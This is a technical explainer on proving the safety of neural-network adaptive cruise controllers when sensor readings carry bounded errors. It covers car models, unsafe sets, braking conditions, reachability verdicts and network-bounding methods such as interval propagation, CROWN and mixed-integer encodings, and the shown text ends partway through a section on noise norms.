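# Safety verification of neural adaptive cruise controllers under observation noise

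## What is being verified, and what does noise on the observations mean?

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a speed the driver has chosen and slows it down behind slower traffic. The controlled car is called the ego vehicle, and the car ahead is the lead vehicle. Sensors on the ego vehicle (radar, lidar or cameras) measure the distance to the lead vehicle, called the gap, and the relative velocity, which is the lead's velocity minus the ego's. A negative relative velocity means the gap is shrinking.

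*Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu, 2026) describes the usual two-level design of an adaptive cruise control system. An upper-level controller turns the readings into a desired acceleration, and a lower-level controller turns that acceleration into throttle or brake. The upper level is commonly a PID controller, a short formula with three tuned constants. The verification problem arises when a neural network replaces this formula, because nobody can tell from the network's weights what it will do in every situation.

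### The network and its control period

A neural cruise controller maps sensor readings and driver settings to one acceleration command. A standard test case comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the test case's network, which has five layers of 20 neurons and takes five inputs: the set speed, the desired time gap, the ego velocity, the gap and the relative velocity. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses a simpler version in which the only inputs are the gap and the relative velocity, and the lead vehicle drives at constant speed.

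Some of these networks learn to imitate a model predictive controller, which at every step solves an optimisation problem over the next few seconds and applies the first command of the solution. Engineers record which command the controller picks in each state and fit the network to the recordings. The ARCH-COMP network stands in for a controller of this type. Teuber and colleagues instead trained their network by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out commands in a simulated car and training favours those that earn reward. Imitation comes with no guarantee because it constrains the network only at the recorded states, not between them. Optimising a reward by trial provides no formal guarantee about the resulting controller either, as Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*.

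Computing a command takes time, so the network cannot act continuously. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller that reads the sensors at a sampling instant, computes a command and holds it until the next sampling instant, while the cars move. The ARCH-COMP benchmark repeats this every 0.1 seconds. At 30 m/s, the ego vehicle travels 3 m before its command can change, so a proof has to cover the positions between sampling instants as well as those at them. One of the four tools in the 2026 competition, immrax, instead treats the network as if it recomputed its command continuously, so its results apply to a slightly different system.

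### Where the noise enters

With exact readings, one control period is a single equation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on applying a network verifier to control problems, gives it as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))).

Here x(t) is the state at the start of period t, which for cruise control includes at least the gap and the relative velocity. The network is π, and f is the motion of the two cars over one period under the held command. (How much detail f contains depends on the car model.) The state occurs twice on the right-hand side, once as the place where the cars really are and once as what the network reads. Noise pulls these two apart:

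x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t) + δ(t))).

δ(t) is the observation noise in period t, the difference between what the controller reads and the true state. It appears only in the input to π, so it can affect the cars' motion only by changing the controller's command. If the network commands full braking for every reading it might receive in some state, noise in that state has no effect.

The noise radius ε limits the size of δ(t). It can be a separate value for each measurement, such as 1 m for the gap and 0.4 m/s for the relative velocity, or a single value after scaling each measurement by its sensor range. With ranges of 100 m and 40 m/s, both of these errors are 1%. Inputs such as the set speed normally have a radius of zero because they are settings, not measurements.

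A proof for a noise radius uses no probabilities and makes no assumption about how the errors arise. As long as each error stays within the radius, the proof covers a sensor that reads 1 m too long for the whole drive, and also an attacker who picks the most damaging error at every step. It guarantees nothing for errors outside the radius, and those are easy to imagine. Bavalatti, Kangralkar and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles*, list heavy rain, fog, strong sun and dirt on the sensor among the causes of false or missing readings. Filtering methods in ordinary cruise control, by contrast, use probabilities. The Kalman filter that Ben Othmane and colleagues study, a standard device for smoothing noisy measurements, typically assumes random errors that average to zero. They show that someone who injects false speed values above a certain threshold can corrupt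 the filter's estimates, though their controller is a PID formula, not a network.

A camera's errors depend on the scene in complicated ways. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, argue that modelling them as an error e added to the true state x still loses no generality, because one can always choose bounds wide enough to contain every error that occurs in use. They concede that this makes the analysis more pessimistic, since a sensor that is accurate at 20 m and poor at 100 m gets the poor bound everywhere. They test their method on a taxiing aircraft and a rover. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) applies the same idea to cruise control with a camera. It uses a bound on how much the image may change to bound the error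 in the estimated distance, then uses that error bound in the safety argument. In that case study, the network estimates the distance from the image, and a separate feedback controller computes the acceleration.

### The safety statement

The property to prove is then:

The state never enters the unsafe set U from any starting state x(0) in the set X₀, under any permitted behaviour of the lead vehicle, and for any sequence of errors δ(0), δ(1), δ(2), … that all stay within the noise radius.

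The set U contains the collision states and, in many benchmarks, also the states in which the gap is shorter than a prescribed safe distance. "Never" means either "not within the next T seconds" or "not on a drive of any length", which are very different claims to prove. The lead vehicle may be allowed a range of accelerations, but published cruise control problems are often much narrower. In the ARCH-COMP benchmark, the lead vehicle brakes with one fixed command and the network receives the true state, so the noise radius is zero.

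The network is fixed before the errors are, which simplifies the problem considerably. Designing the best possible controller for noisy readings is a game with hidden information. Checking a given one is not, because the controller has no decisions left to make, and Lin and colleagues build their method on this. What remains is a search over starting states, lead behaviour and errors. To refute the statement, one bad combination is enough. (A related search looks for the smallest noise radius at which a bad combination exists.)

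Two other kinds of uncertainty look similar to observation noise when written down. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) defines all three for systems other than cruise control: a set of possible starting states, measurement noise on what the network reads, and process noise added directly to the next state. To see how much they differ, using invented numbers, suppose the true gap is 40 m and the error is 1 m.

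- **Uncertain start.** The cars begin somewhere between 39 and 41 m apart. The network reads the true gap from the first period on and can correct for it.
- **Disturbance of the motion.** Something shifts the true gap by up to 1 m in every period. If the shifts all point the same way and nothing counteracts them, the gap is 50 m off after 50 periods.
- **Observation noise.** The network reads 41 m and brakes, say, 0.2 m/s² less than it should. After one period of 0.1 seconds the true gap is 1 mm shorter than it would have been. If the same shortfall lasts for 5 seconds, the gap is 2.5 m shorter and the cars are approaching each other 1 m/s faster.

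Observation noise has little effect in any one period but becomes harmful when it persists. A proof that covers one of the three does not necessarily cover another, and to know which one a paper means by "disturbance", one has to check where the symbol appears in its equations. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) puts the perturbation in the motion and gives the network the exact state. The same holds for the one ARCH-COMP benchmark with an explicit error term, a unicycle model whose acceleration may be off by up to 0.0001. One can convert observation noise into a disturbance of the motion, but only after working out how much a change in the reading can change the command.

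### Why checking the network alone is not enough

Open-loop verification, as Akinwande and colleagues define it, certifies the network in isolation. A typical result would be that for every reading within 1 m of 40 m, the commanded braking lies between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s². This doesn't establish whether the cars will collide, because whether 2 m/s² is enough depends on how fast the cars are approaching and on what the network commands over the following seconds. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car whose present state is safe but which is already going too fast for any available braking command to prevent a later crash. The mistake happened many periods earlier, when nothing looked wrong. Noise may also produce a clearly bad command that the next command corrects.

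Safety is therefore a property of the closed loop of controller and cars, since each command changes the state that the controller reads next. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained one cruise control network and tested it with two models of the cars, using exact readings and a scenario where the lead vehicle suddenly brakes. With a linear model, the network kept the prescribed safe distance when the lead vehicle started at 29 to 30 m/s, and failed when it started below 27 m/s. With a nonlinear model that included a small friction term, it failed in every case. The network was the same in both tests, so examining it alone could not have predicted the difference. Any closed-loop proof likewise holds for the equations of motion it uses, and applies to a real car only as far as those equations do.

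Open-loop checks are still useful. Teuber and colleagues first prove that a family of acceleration strategies is safe in the closed loop, then check that the network always stays within that family. The second step involves only the network, but the property it checks comes from the physics.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

Simulating a closed loop is a good way to find failures, but it cannot show that there are none. A 5-second run with a period of 0.1 seconds and two noisy readings involves 100 separate errors. Even if each error took only its smallest or largest permitted value, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, for a single starting state. The worst error may also lie between those two values, because a network's output need not rise or fall steadily with its input.

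Verification tools compute with sets instead. The reachable set contains all states that the closed loop can enter from the allowed starting states under the allowed noise. If it does not touch U, the system is safe. Computing this set exactly is usually infeasible, so the tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and may be larger. If the over-approximation does not touch U, neither does the reachable set. This containment makes set-based methods sound, meaning that they never classify an unsafe system as safe. If the over-approximation does touch U, the system may still be safe, because the overlap may consist only of states that no real run enters.

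That asymmetry is why there are three verdicts. "Verified" means that an over-approximation does not touch the unsafe set. "Falsified" means that there is a known run that enters the unsafe set, including, for noisy readings, the errors that produce it. "Unknown" means that neither has been shown. When its over-approximation touches the unsafe set, Tran and colleagues' tool simulates 1,000 random cases and returns "unsafe" if one of them fails and "unknown" otherwise. CORA, another of the ARCH-COMP tools, recomputes a failing simulation with sets before it reports a violation, because numerical errors in the run could have produced the failure ("simulations are not sound").

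In its 2026 results, CORA verified 14 of 23 problem instances (one of them only for a smaller set of starting states), falsified 7 and left 2 unknown. The verified instances include the cruise control problem, in which the controller receives exact readings. An unknown result reveals little about the system. In one such case, a spacecraft docking problem, the set of reachable states CORA computed grew too large to be useful, but the simulated runs looked stable and the controller may well be safe.

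Better tools will reduce the number of unknowns but cannot eliminate them for drives of unlimited length. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every network and every system it controls, whether the loop ever reaches a given set of states. The proof builds a network that carries out one instruction of a simple computer each time it runs, so running the loop executes a program. Deciding whether the loop reaches the bad set then means deciding whether the program halts, which is undecidable in general. The controlled system in the proof only copies the network's output into the next state, so the problem is undecidable even when the physics is simple. Exact readings are the special case of a zero noise radius, so allowing noise cannot make the general problem easier. This result does not rule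 out a proof for a particular network in a particular car.

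## How are the lead car and the ego car modelled, and what counts as unsafe?

To check the safety statement, a tool needs definitions of the motion f and the unsafe set U. Most work on neural cruise control uses one of two models. The larger model tracks the position, velocity and acceleration of each car, while the smaller tracks only the gap and the relative velocity. As published, both have a noise radius of zero.

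### The six-state benchmark

In the ARCH-COMP benchmark, as Sasaki and colleagues state it, each car has a position s, a velocity w and an acceleration α. Both cars obey the same equations, in which a prime marks a rate of change:

s′ = w

w′ = α

α′ = −2α + 2c − 0.0001w²

The command c is a car's target acceleration. The ego car's command is the network's output, held constant for 0.1 seconds at a time, and the lead car's is −2 m/s² throughout.

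The third equation makes the cars respond to commands with a lag. Ignoring drag, a car that starts with zero acceleration and receives a constant command c has acceleration c(1 − e^(−2t)) after t seconds, which is 18% of the command at the end of the first control period and 63% after half a second. The last term represents air drag, although it acts on the rate of change of the acceleration and real drag would act on the acceleration itself. At 30 m/s, it eventually leaves the acceleration 0.045 m/s² below the command. This hardly changes the motion, but the w² makes the equations nonlinear, so tools that handle only linear systems can't be applied to them directly.

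At the start, the lead vehicle drives at 32 to 32.2 m/s and the ego vehicle at 30 to 30.2 m/s, with a gap of 79 to 100 m. The specification is that for the next 5 seconds the gap never falls below

10 + 1.4 × ego velocity,

where 10 is in metres and 1.4 is the desired time gap in seconds. At the starting velocities this comes to about 52 m, so the ego vehicle begins with at least 26 m to spare.

A controller that always output zero would meet this specification. Ignoring drag, the ego vehicle would hold its speed of 30.2 m/s. In the least favourable start, the gap is 79 m and the lead is travelling at 32 m/s. Over the 5 seconds, the lead slows to 23 m/s and covers 139.5 m, while the ego vehicle covers 151 m. The gap shrinks to 67.5 m, which is still 15 m more than required. To violate the specification, the network would have to accelerate the ego vehicle towards the braking car, for example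 with a steady command of about 0.9 m/s².

If the lead car kept braking and the ego car kept its speed, the gap would become unsafe only after the verification horizon, between 6 and 7 seconds into the scenario, and the cars would collide shortly after 10 seconds. Verifying the benchmark still takes work, because a tool has to rule out unexpected behaviour by the network in every reachable state. But observation noise can cause a violation within the horizon only by making the network accelerate when it shouldn't, so a large tolerable noise radius on this benchmark would be weak evidence that the network can brake safely in an emergency.

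### The two-state relative model

Teuber and colleagues use a much smaller model, and Kresse and colleagues adopt it from them. Its state is the gap p and the relative velocity v, and the controller chooses the relative acceleration a:

p′ = v

v′ = a

The lead vehicle drives at constant speed, so a is simply the ego vehicle's deceleration, positive when it brakes. Over one control period of length T, with the command held constant, the equations have an exact solution:

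p(t+1) = p(t) + T·v(t) + ½T²·a(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + T·a(t)

with T = 0.1 seconds. (The signs need some care in the papers. Teuber and colleagues write the motion with v′ = −a in one place, but the conditions they derive for the network use +a, as Kresse and colleagues do throughout.)

Both groups allow relative accelerations of up to 100 m/s² in either direction, about ten times what a car can achieve on dry asphalt. Teuber and colleagues verify their networks for gaps of 0 to 100 m and relative velocities of up to 200 m/s (720 km/h). Commands also take full effect immediately, without the benchmark's delay, so the relative velocity can change by 10 m/s in a single control period, which would take a real car at least a second.

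These numbers look absurd, but they can be rescaled to plausible ones. Because the equations are linear, dividing every distance, velocity and acceleration by ten while leaving time unchanged gives another valid model. The rescaled car has a braking limit of 10 m/s², at gaps of up to 10 m and relative velocities of up to 20 m/s. That is plausible in dense traffic, except that the brakes still respond instantly. Errors shrink by the same factor, so if a controller in the original model tolerates an error of 1 m in the gap, the corresponding controller in the rescaled model tolerates 10 cm. Any noise radius quoted in metres from this model should therefore come with the braking limit.

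### Two different unsafe sets

Teuber and colleagues and Kresse and colleagues both define a state as unsafe when p ≤ 0, meaning that the cars touch or overlap. In the benchmark, a state is already unsafe when the cars are still tens of metres apart. Sasaki and colleagues describe the benchmark as a check for collisions, but the tools check whether the cars keep the safe distance. Proving the benchmark's property therefore rules out collisions during the 5 seconds, but a counterexample may show only that the ego car follows too closely.

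The benchmark's rule doesn't guarantee that a collision is still avoidable, even though it looks like the stricter one. It depends on the ego vehicle's velocity but ignores the lead's. For example, the rule requires a gap of 52 m at 30 m/s, so it allows an ego vehicle at that speed to be 55 m behind a stationary car. But the ego vehicle needs 56 m to stop when braking at 8 m/s², and about 70 m with the benchmark's delayed response, so it will crash whatever its controller does. The rule also forbids some states in which the gap isn't shrinking, such as when both cars travel at 30 m/s with a gap of 45 m.

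In a model with the unsafe set p ≤ 0, p has to be the gap from bumper to bumper. If p were the distance between the centres of two cars 4.5 m long, a controller could be proved safe even if the cars overlapped by almost a whole car length. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) treat each car as a point and give both cars a length L, so a collision occurs when the points are less than L apart.

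Full braking in every state would satisfy both specifications, because neither unsafe set requires the car to make progress. Training stops the network from doing this. Kresse and colleagues' reward favours gentle commands and imposes a penalty of 800 points if the gap grows beyond 200 m, compared with 2,000 for a collision.

### The braking condition and the losing set

In the two-state model, one can work out exactly from which states even full braking comes too late.

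Let B be the largest available braking rate, and suppose that the cars are approaching each other, so v is negative. Under full braking the relative velocity after τ seconds is v + Bτ, which reaches zero at τ = −v/B. Until then the gap shrinks, and afterwards it doesn't have to shrink any more. The smallest gap is therefore the one at that moment:

p + v·(−v/B) + ½B·(v/B)² = p − v²/(2B).

The ego vehicle can avoid a collision if the smallest gap under full braking is positive, which gives the braking condition 2Bp > v². Softer braking makes the smallest gap smaller, so if full braking can't prevent a collision, softer braking can't either. The losing set consists of the states with 2Bp ≤ v² and v < 0, together with the collision states. Its boundary is a parabola because the gap needed to avoid a collision grows with the square of the approach speed.

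| Approach speed | Gap needed at 100 m/s² | Gap needed at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.5 m | 6.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 2 m | 25 m |
| 30 m/s | 4.5 m | 56 m |
| 40 m/s | 8 m | 100 m |

The condition differs slightly between the two papers. Teuber and colleagues require 2Bp ≥ v² and p > 0. When 2Bp equals v², full braking ends with the bumpers just touching at zero relative speed. Kresse and colleagues exclude this case with a strict inequality, and also replace v by zero when the cars are moving apart. Without that replacement, the condition would reject harmless states, such as a gap of 1 m with a relative velocity of +20 m/s, where the cars are separating but v² is 400 and 2Bp is only 200.

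The losing set depends on the brakes, the lead vehicle's behaviour and the true state, not on the network or its readings. Observation noise therefore doesn't move the set's boundary, but only makes it harder for the controller to stay outside the set. Working out how much extra gap this requires takes a proof over unlimited time, which builds on the braking condition. The six-state benchmark has no losing set that can be written down in the same way, because its equations don't limit how much braking the network can command.

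### What the lead vehicle is allowed to do

The braking condition assumes that the lead car travels at constant speed. When both cars travel at the same speed, v is zero and the condition reduces to p > 0, so driving at 30 m/s with a gap of 10 cm counts as safe for a drive of any length. Such a proof does not cover braking by the lead car, the most common hazard of following one.

Suppose the lead car can brake at up to 8 m/s² until it stops, while the ego car starts braking at most 0.1 seconds later and can count on only 6 m/s², perhaps because it is heavily loaded. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the lead car stops after 56 m. The ego car travels 3 m before it starts braking and another 75 m while braking, so it needs an initial gap of about 22 m. At 10 m/s, it needs only about 3 m. The initial relative velocity is zero in both cases, so a network whose only inputs are the gap and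 the relative velocity cannot distinguish them. It would have to keep a 22 m gap at both speeds or take the ego velocity as a further input.

In the ARCH-COMP benchmark, the lead car brakes in only one way, with a mild, fixed command of −2 m/s². The result doesn't cover harder braking, a lead car that brakes, recovers and brakes again, or one that starts slower than the ego car. Whether the controller has to act at all depends on the braking command. With −8 m/s² and the same least favourable start, an ego car that held its speed would fall below the required distance after 3.3 seconds, well within the horizon.

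In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020), the lead car moves randomly, drawing its acceleration at every step from a normal distribution with its tails cut off. The probabilities matter for training, but the proof uses only worst-case bounds on the motion, which must contain everything the random lead can do. The proof covers a bounded number of steps and certifies the network together with a simpler, verified controller that takes over when the network's command could take the car outside a set of states already shown to be safe. Without this backup, two standard learning methods violated the safety property during training, one an average of 4 times per run and the other 673 times.

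Prebet and colleagues make the most permissive assumption about the other car, which may pick any acceleration between a braking limit and an engine limit and change it at any moment, not just when the ego vehicle reads its sensors. The model uses absolute speeds between zero and a maximum V, so neither car can reverse. It also distinguishes the hardest braking any car may manage from the weaker braking the ego vehicle can always rely on. The ego vehicle's reaction time may vary as long as it stays below T, so the proof doesn't depend on a perfectly regular clock.

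The rule against reversing fixes a flaw in the simpler models. In the benchmark's equations, a car under a constant command of −2 m/s² would slow to zero after about 16 seconds and then drive backwards, but the 5-second horizon ends before this happens. Prebet and colleagues set a car's acceleration to zero when it stops, and the ego vehicle detects the change only at its next reading.

Even this model has just one lane, with a car ahead or behind. A car that cuts in from the next lane can instantly create a short gap, which no bound on acceleration accounts for. Prebet and colleagues found a more practical problem in a published case study, whose written specification and driving simulator didn't agree. They attribute unsafe behaviour in the trained networks partly to this mismatch, since a network learns from the simulator and not from the specification.

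### Collisions between samples

Sasaki and colleagues define the benchmark in continuous time, so the safe distance has to hold at every moment of the 5 seconds. For tools that work in discrete steps, the competition prescribes forward Euler integration, which computes the next state as the current state plus 0.1 seconds times its current rate of change. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande and colleagues) and *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) both use this version. In *Polyhedral Enclosures*, the unsafe set applies only at the time steps, from step 0 to step 50.

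Euler steps don't reproduce the motion exactly. A command changes the acceleration after one step, the velocity after two and the position only after three. Ignoring drag, Euler steps put the benchmark's lead vehicle 140 m from its starting point after 5 seconds, instead of 139.5 m. If the ego vehicle holds its speed, the computed gap is then half a metre too long, so the situation looks safer than it is. This error is harmless when the margin is 15 m, but it would matter in a scenario with a much smaller margin.

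The second change is that nobody checks what happens between the steps. In the two-state model, suppose the gap is 15 cm, the cars approach each other at 5 m/s, and the network commands a relative acceleration of 80 m/s². At the next sample, the gap is 5 cm and the cars are moving apart at 3 m/s. Both sampled states satisfy the braking condition, but the gap is −0.6 cm after 0.0625 seconds, which means the cars have already collided. Full braking at 100 m/s² would have left a gap of 2.5 cm.

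Under a constant relative acceleration a, the gap between two samples can dip at most aT²/8 below the smaller of the two sampled values. With T = 0.1 seconds, this is 12.5 cm at 100 m/s² and about 1 cm at a braking rate that a real car can reach. A discrete-time proof for cruise control can therefore cover the time between samples if a small margin is added to the unsafe set, provided that the steps follow the exact motion. Here, the error from Euler integration is larger than the dip between samples.

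Teuber and colleagues avoid the problem by putting the time between samples into the condition on the network's command. When the network chooses a new acceleration a, the state at the end of the period must satisfy the braking condition:

2B(p + Tv + ½T²a) > (v + Ta)².

In addition, one of three conditions must hold: the cars are still approaching each other when the period ends (−v > Ta), so the gap is smallest then; they are already moving apart when the period begins (v > 0); or the gap reaches its minimum during the period and is still positive at that point (v² < 2ap). The command in the example fails this test, because v² is 25 and 2ap is 24.

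Kresse and colleagues compute with sets of states and enclose every state the system can reach before the next sample. For a rectangle of gaps p and relative velocities v, the smallest possible gap comes from the smallest p and the smallest v. They evaluate this gap as a function of time at both ends of each time segment and at any turning point in between. Their program divides each sampling period into 10 segments and retries with 100 if it finds a possible violation.

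### Which inputs can be wrong

Of the benchmark network's five inputs, only the ego velocity, the gap and the relative velocity are measurements and can carry noise. Both inputs in the two-state model are measurements.

None of the networks takes acceleration as an input, so the benchmark's network can detect that the lead is braking only through the relative velocity and the gap. These change slowly at first because the car's response is delayed. After 0.1 seconds the lead has lost just 0.02 m/s, and an error of 0.4 m/s in the relative velocity can hide the braking for about half a second. An error in the ego velocity can instead shift the gap the controller aims for, because the safe distance includes 1.4 times that velocity. If the reading is 0.5 m/s too low, the controller may aim for a gap that is 0.7 m too short.

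One could add the noise to the six state variables or to the five network inputs, and the two choices give different problems. Akinwande and colleagues describe a fixed first layer that computes the network's inputs from the state, for example the gap as the difference of the two positions. Adding errors of up to 1 m to every position before this layer could make the gap wrong by up to 2 m. Errors in the two velocities would also add up in the relative velocity, and an ego velocity that reads too high would always lower the relative velocity by the same amount. A real car measures the gap and the relative velocity directly and has no sensor for the absolute position of the car ahead. The noise therefore belongs after the fixed layer, with a separate radius for each of the three measured inputs.

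## How far can a bounded observation error change the acceleration command?

Observation noise affects the cars' motion only through the acceleration command, so we first compute the range of commands it can produce. If each reading can be wrong by up to its noise radius, the possible readings for a given true state form a box around that state. The command interval is the set of commands the controller gives for all readings in this box. It has no gaps because the outputs of the networks considered here vary continuously with the readings.

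Replacing the noise with the exact command interval does not change which next states the cars can reach from a fixed true state. In the two-state model, the lower end of the interval is the dangerous one, because softer braking leaves a smaller gap and a faster approach at the end of the period.

### A controller with an exact answer

Take the controller

a = 0.2(30 − p) − v,

with the gap p in metres and the relative velocity v in metres per second. It aims for a gap of 30 m. Each missing metre adds 0.2 m/s² of braking, and each metre per second of approach speed adds 1 m/s². At a gap of 40 m and a relative velocity of −5 m/s, it commands 3 m/s².

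If the gap reading is wrong by δp and the velocity reading by δv, the command changes by −0.2δp − δv. With errors of up to 1 m and 0.5 m/s, the change is at most 0.2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.7 m/s². The worst case for safety is when the gap reads 1 m too long and the relative velocity reads 0.5 m/s too high, because the lead vehicle then seems farther away and the gap seems to close more slowly. In the state above, the command can range from 2.3 to 3.7 m/s² and can reach both ends.

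Over one period of 0.1 seconds, a command error of 0.7 m/s² changes the relative velocity by 0.07 m/s and the gap by 3.5 mm. The critical radius of this controller depends on how such changes build up over many periods. The largest command error of any linear controller can be calculated the same way, by multiplying the size of each coefficient by the noise radius of its input and adding the results.

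### Intervals and straight lines

A neuron in a typical control network forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies the function relu(y) = max(0, y). If each of these sums keeps the same sign throughout the box of readings, the network is a linear formula on that box and the calculation above is exact. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, whose sum is negative for some readings in the box and positive for others.

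A network of two neurons is enough to compare the methods:

relu(z) − relu(z − 1).

The controller computes a braking level z, as a fraction of full braking, which is then clipped to the range from 0 to 1. If observation errors can put z anywhere between 0 and 2, the commanded braking lies between 0 and 1.

Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. Here relu(z) lies in [0, 2] and relu(z − 1) in [0, 1], so their difference lies in [−1, 2]. Since an output of 1 means full braking at 8 m/s², this range runs from accelerating towards the lead vehicle at 8 m/s² to braking at 16 m/s². The value −1 would require z to be 0 in the first neuron and 2 in the second. Interval propagation allows this because it doesn't record that both neurons have the same input. It takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but its limits can be loose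 even when there are no unstable neurons. For z between 1.2 and 1.8, the output is always 1, while interval propagation gives 0.4 to 1.6.

Linear relaxation keeps the connection to the input by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. CROWN is a widely used version. In the example, relu(z) is simply z because z is never negative. The other neuron has the input y = z − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. The line joining the endpoints of its graph lies above it, so relu(y) ≤ (y + 1)/2 = z/2. From below, any line αy with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do. Substituting both lines gives

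z/2 ≤ output ≤ z − α(z − 1).

The lower bound is smallest at z = 0, where it equals 0. The upper bound is largest at z = 2, where it equals 2 − α. With α = 0 the computed range is [0, 2], and with α = 1 it is [0, 1], which is the true range.

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a tool can search for a good one without risking soundness. α-CROWN, which Akinwande and colleagues build on, uses gradient methods to adjust the slopes of all unstable neurons together. In larger networks, the bounds are usually still somewhat loose even with the best slopes. For a neuron whose input runs from −r to r, the upper line is r/2 above the true output when the input is 0. Increasing the noise radius therefore loosens the bounds both by making more neurons unstable and by increasing the error at each of them.

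For a complete controller, linear relaxation produces a lower and an upper bound on the network's command, both linear in the readings. Evaluating these bounds over the box uses the same sum as for the linear controller.

### Splitting into cases

Loose bounds can be tightened by splitting the input range and bounding each piece separately. Splitting the example at z = 1 leaves no unstable neuron on either side, so linear relaxation is exact on both halves. Interval propagation needs many more splits, because its upper limit on a piece of width h above z = 1 is still 1 + h. Reducing the excess to 0.01 takes about 100 pieces. A grid this fine has 10,000 cells for two noisy readings and a million for three, which is feasible for cruise control but not for a camera image with thousands of pixels.

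Branch-and-bound splits only the cases whose bounds don't yet settle the question, which avoids a uniform grid. It can split the box of readings, or it can split on an unstable neuron by treating "sum positive" and "sum negative" as separate cases. Akinwande and colleagues explain that ordinary linear relaxation bounds each neuron separately, so it can't use the sign condition from a neuron split elsewhere in the network. β-CROWN includes this condition in the bound through an adjustable penalty, which it optimises along with the slopes.

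Results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) show the value of splitting. The ACAS Xu benchmark consists of aircraft collision avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons, about three times as many neurons as the ARCH-COMP cruise controller. The best tools proved 139 of the benchmark's 186 properties and refuted the other 47. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved 54. With only five inputs to split, Agate, an unfinished tool that combines input splitting with the looser bounds of plain intervals, proved 85.

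### Exact encodings

A mixed-integer linear program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. To encode an unstable neuron h = relu(y) whose input lies between l and u, one adds a variable b that is either 0 or 1, with the constraints

h ≥ 0, h ≥ y, h ≤ u·b, h ≤ y − l(1 − b).

Setting b = 0 forces h to be 0, and setting b = 1 forces h to equal y. A solver can then minimise and maximise the command over the box. For the clipped command, it finds the exact range, [0, 1]. If b can also take fractional values, the constraints only require h to stay below the straight line that CROWN uses, so the looseness comes entirely from allowing those values.

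In the worst case, the number of combinations doubles with each unstable neuron, so twenty unstable neurons give about a million. Such encodings do not scale to large networks, as Akinwande and colleagues note, but they remain useful for small ones. For example, α,β-CROWN, the tool that combines the methods above, uses a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks and gives it tight values of l and u from α-CROWN.

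Tran and colleagues measured the trade-off between precision and time for a different family of methods, which push sets through the network. They checked one property on 45 ACAS Xu networks, 42 of which satisfy it. With zonotopes, a fast but coarse kind of set, they proved 2 of the 42 in 3 seconds. With approximate star sets, which keep more of the relationships between neurons, they proved 29 in 52 seconds. With exact star sets, which are split wherever a neuron is unstable, they settled all 45 in 1,371 seconds. Tools have become much faster since 2020, but these times show how much longer the last third of the proofs can take.

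Most verifiers return a yes-or-no result, such as whether the command is at least 2.3 m/s² for every reading in the box. Binary search over this threshold locates one end of the command interval. Ten queries narrow a range of 8 m/s² to less than 0.01 m/s², provided that the verifier resolves all of them.

### Lipschitz bounds

If the controller has Lipschitz constant L, an observation error changes the acceleration command by at most L times the size of the error, whatever the state. Once L is known, multiplying it by any noise radius gives a bound on the command error without running the verifier again.

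The easiest way to get such a constant is to multiply bounds on each layer's amplification. In the clipping example, the first layer passes on changes in z at the same size and the second can double them, so L = 2. The interval for z is [0, 2], and the output at its centre is 1, so the bound on the output is [−1, 3], which is looser than the one from plain intervals. The smallest valid constant is 1, but even this gives only [0, 2], because a single constant can't represent that the output is flat above z = 1. The excess multiplies across layers. If the bound for each of five layers is twice the amplification that really occurs, the product is 32 times too large.

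| Method | Bound on the clipped command | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, layer by layer | −1 to 3 | One calculation for all states |
| Plain intervals | −1 to 2 | About two runs of the network |
| Linear relaxation, slope 0 | 0 to 2 | A backward pass through the network |
| Linear relaxation, slope 1 | 0 to 1 | The same, plus a search for the slope |
| Exact encoding | 0 to 1 | Up to twice the work per unstable neuron |

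### What a single noise radius means

A controller may respond differently to distance and velocity errors. The linear controller reacts five times as strongly to a velocity error of 1 m/s as to a distance error of 1 m. If both readings have the same error radius ε in these units, the command can be wrong by up to 1.2ε. Expressing velocity in km/h while keeping the same numerical value of ε shrinks the allowed velocity error by a factor of 3.6 and lowers the maximum command error to 0.48ε, but it does not make the controller more robust.

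Dividing each measurement by a range removes the units, but the range still has to be chosen. With the ranges from the earlier example, 100 m and 40 m/s, a noise radius of 1% can change the linear controller's command by up to 0.6 m/s².

Teuber and colleagues extend their velocity range to 200 m/s, so the same 1% allows an error of 2 m/s, and the command can be wrong by 2.2 m/s². A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the ranges it refers to. It is clearest to state a separate radius for each measurement in physical units, even when the network rescales its inputs internally and the verifier receives the radius in rescaled units.

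The choice of norm, the rule that combines several errors into one size, matters as well. Take 1 m and 0.5 m/s as the unit for each error and set the radius to 1. For the linear controller, three common norms give three answers:

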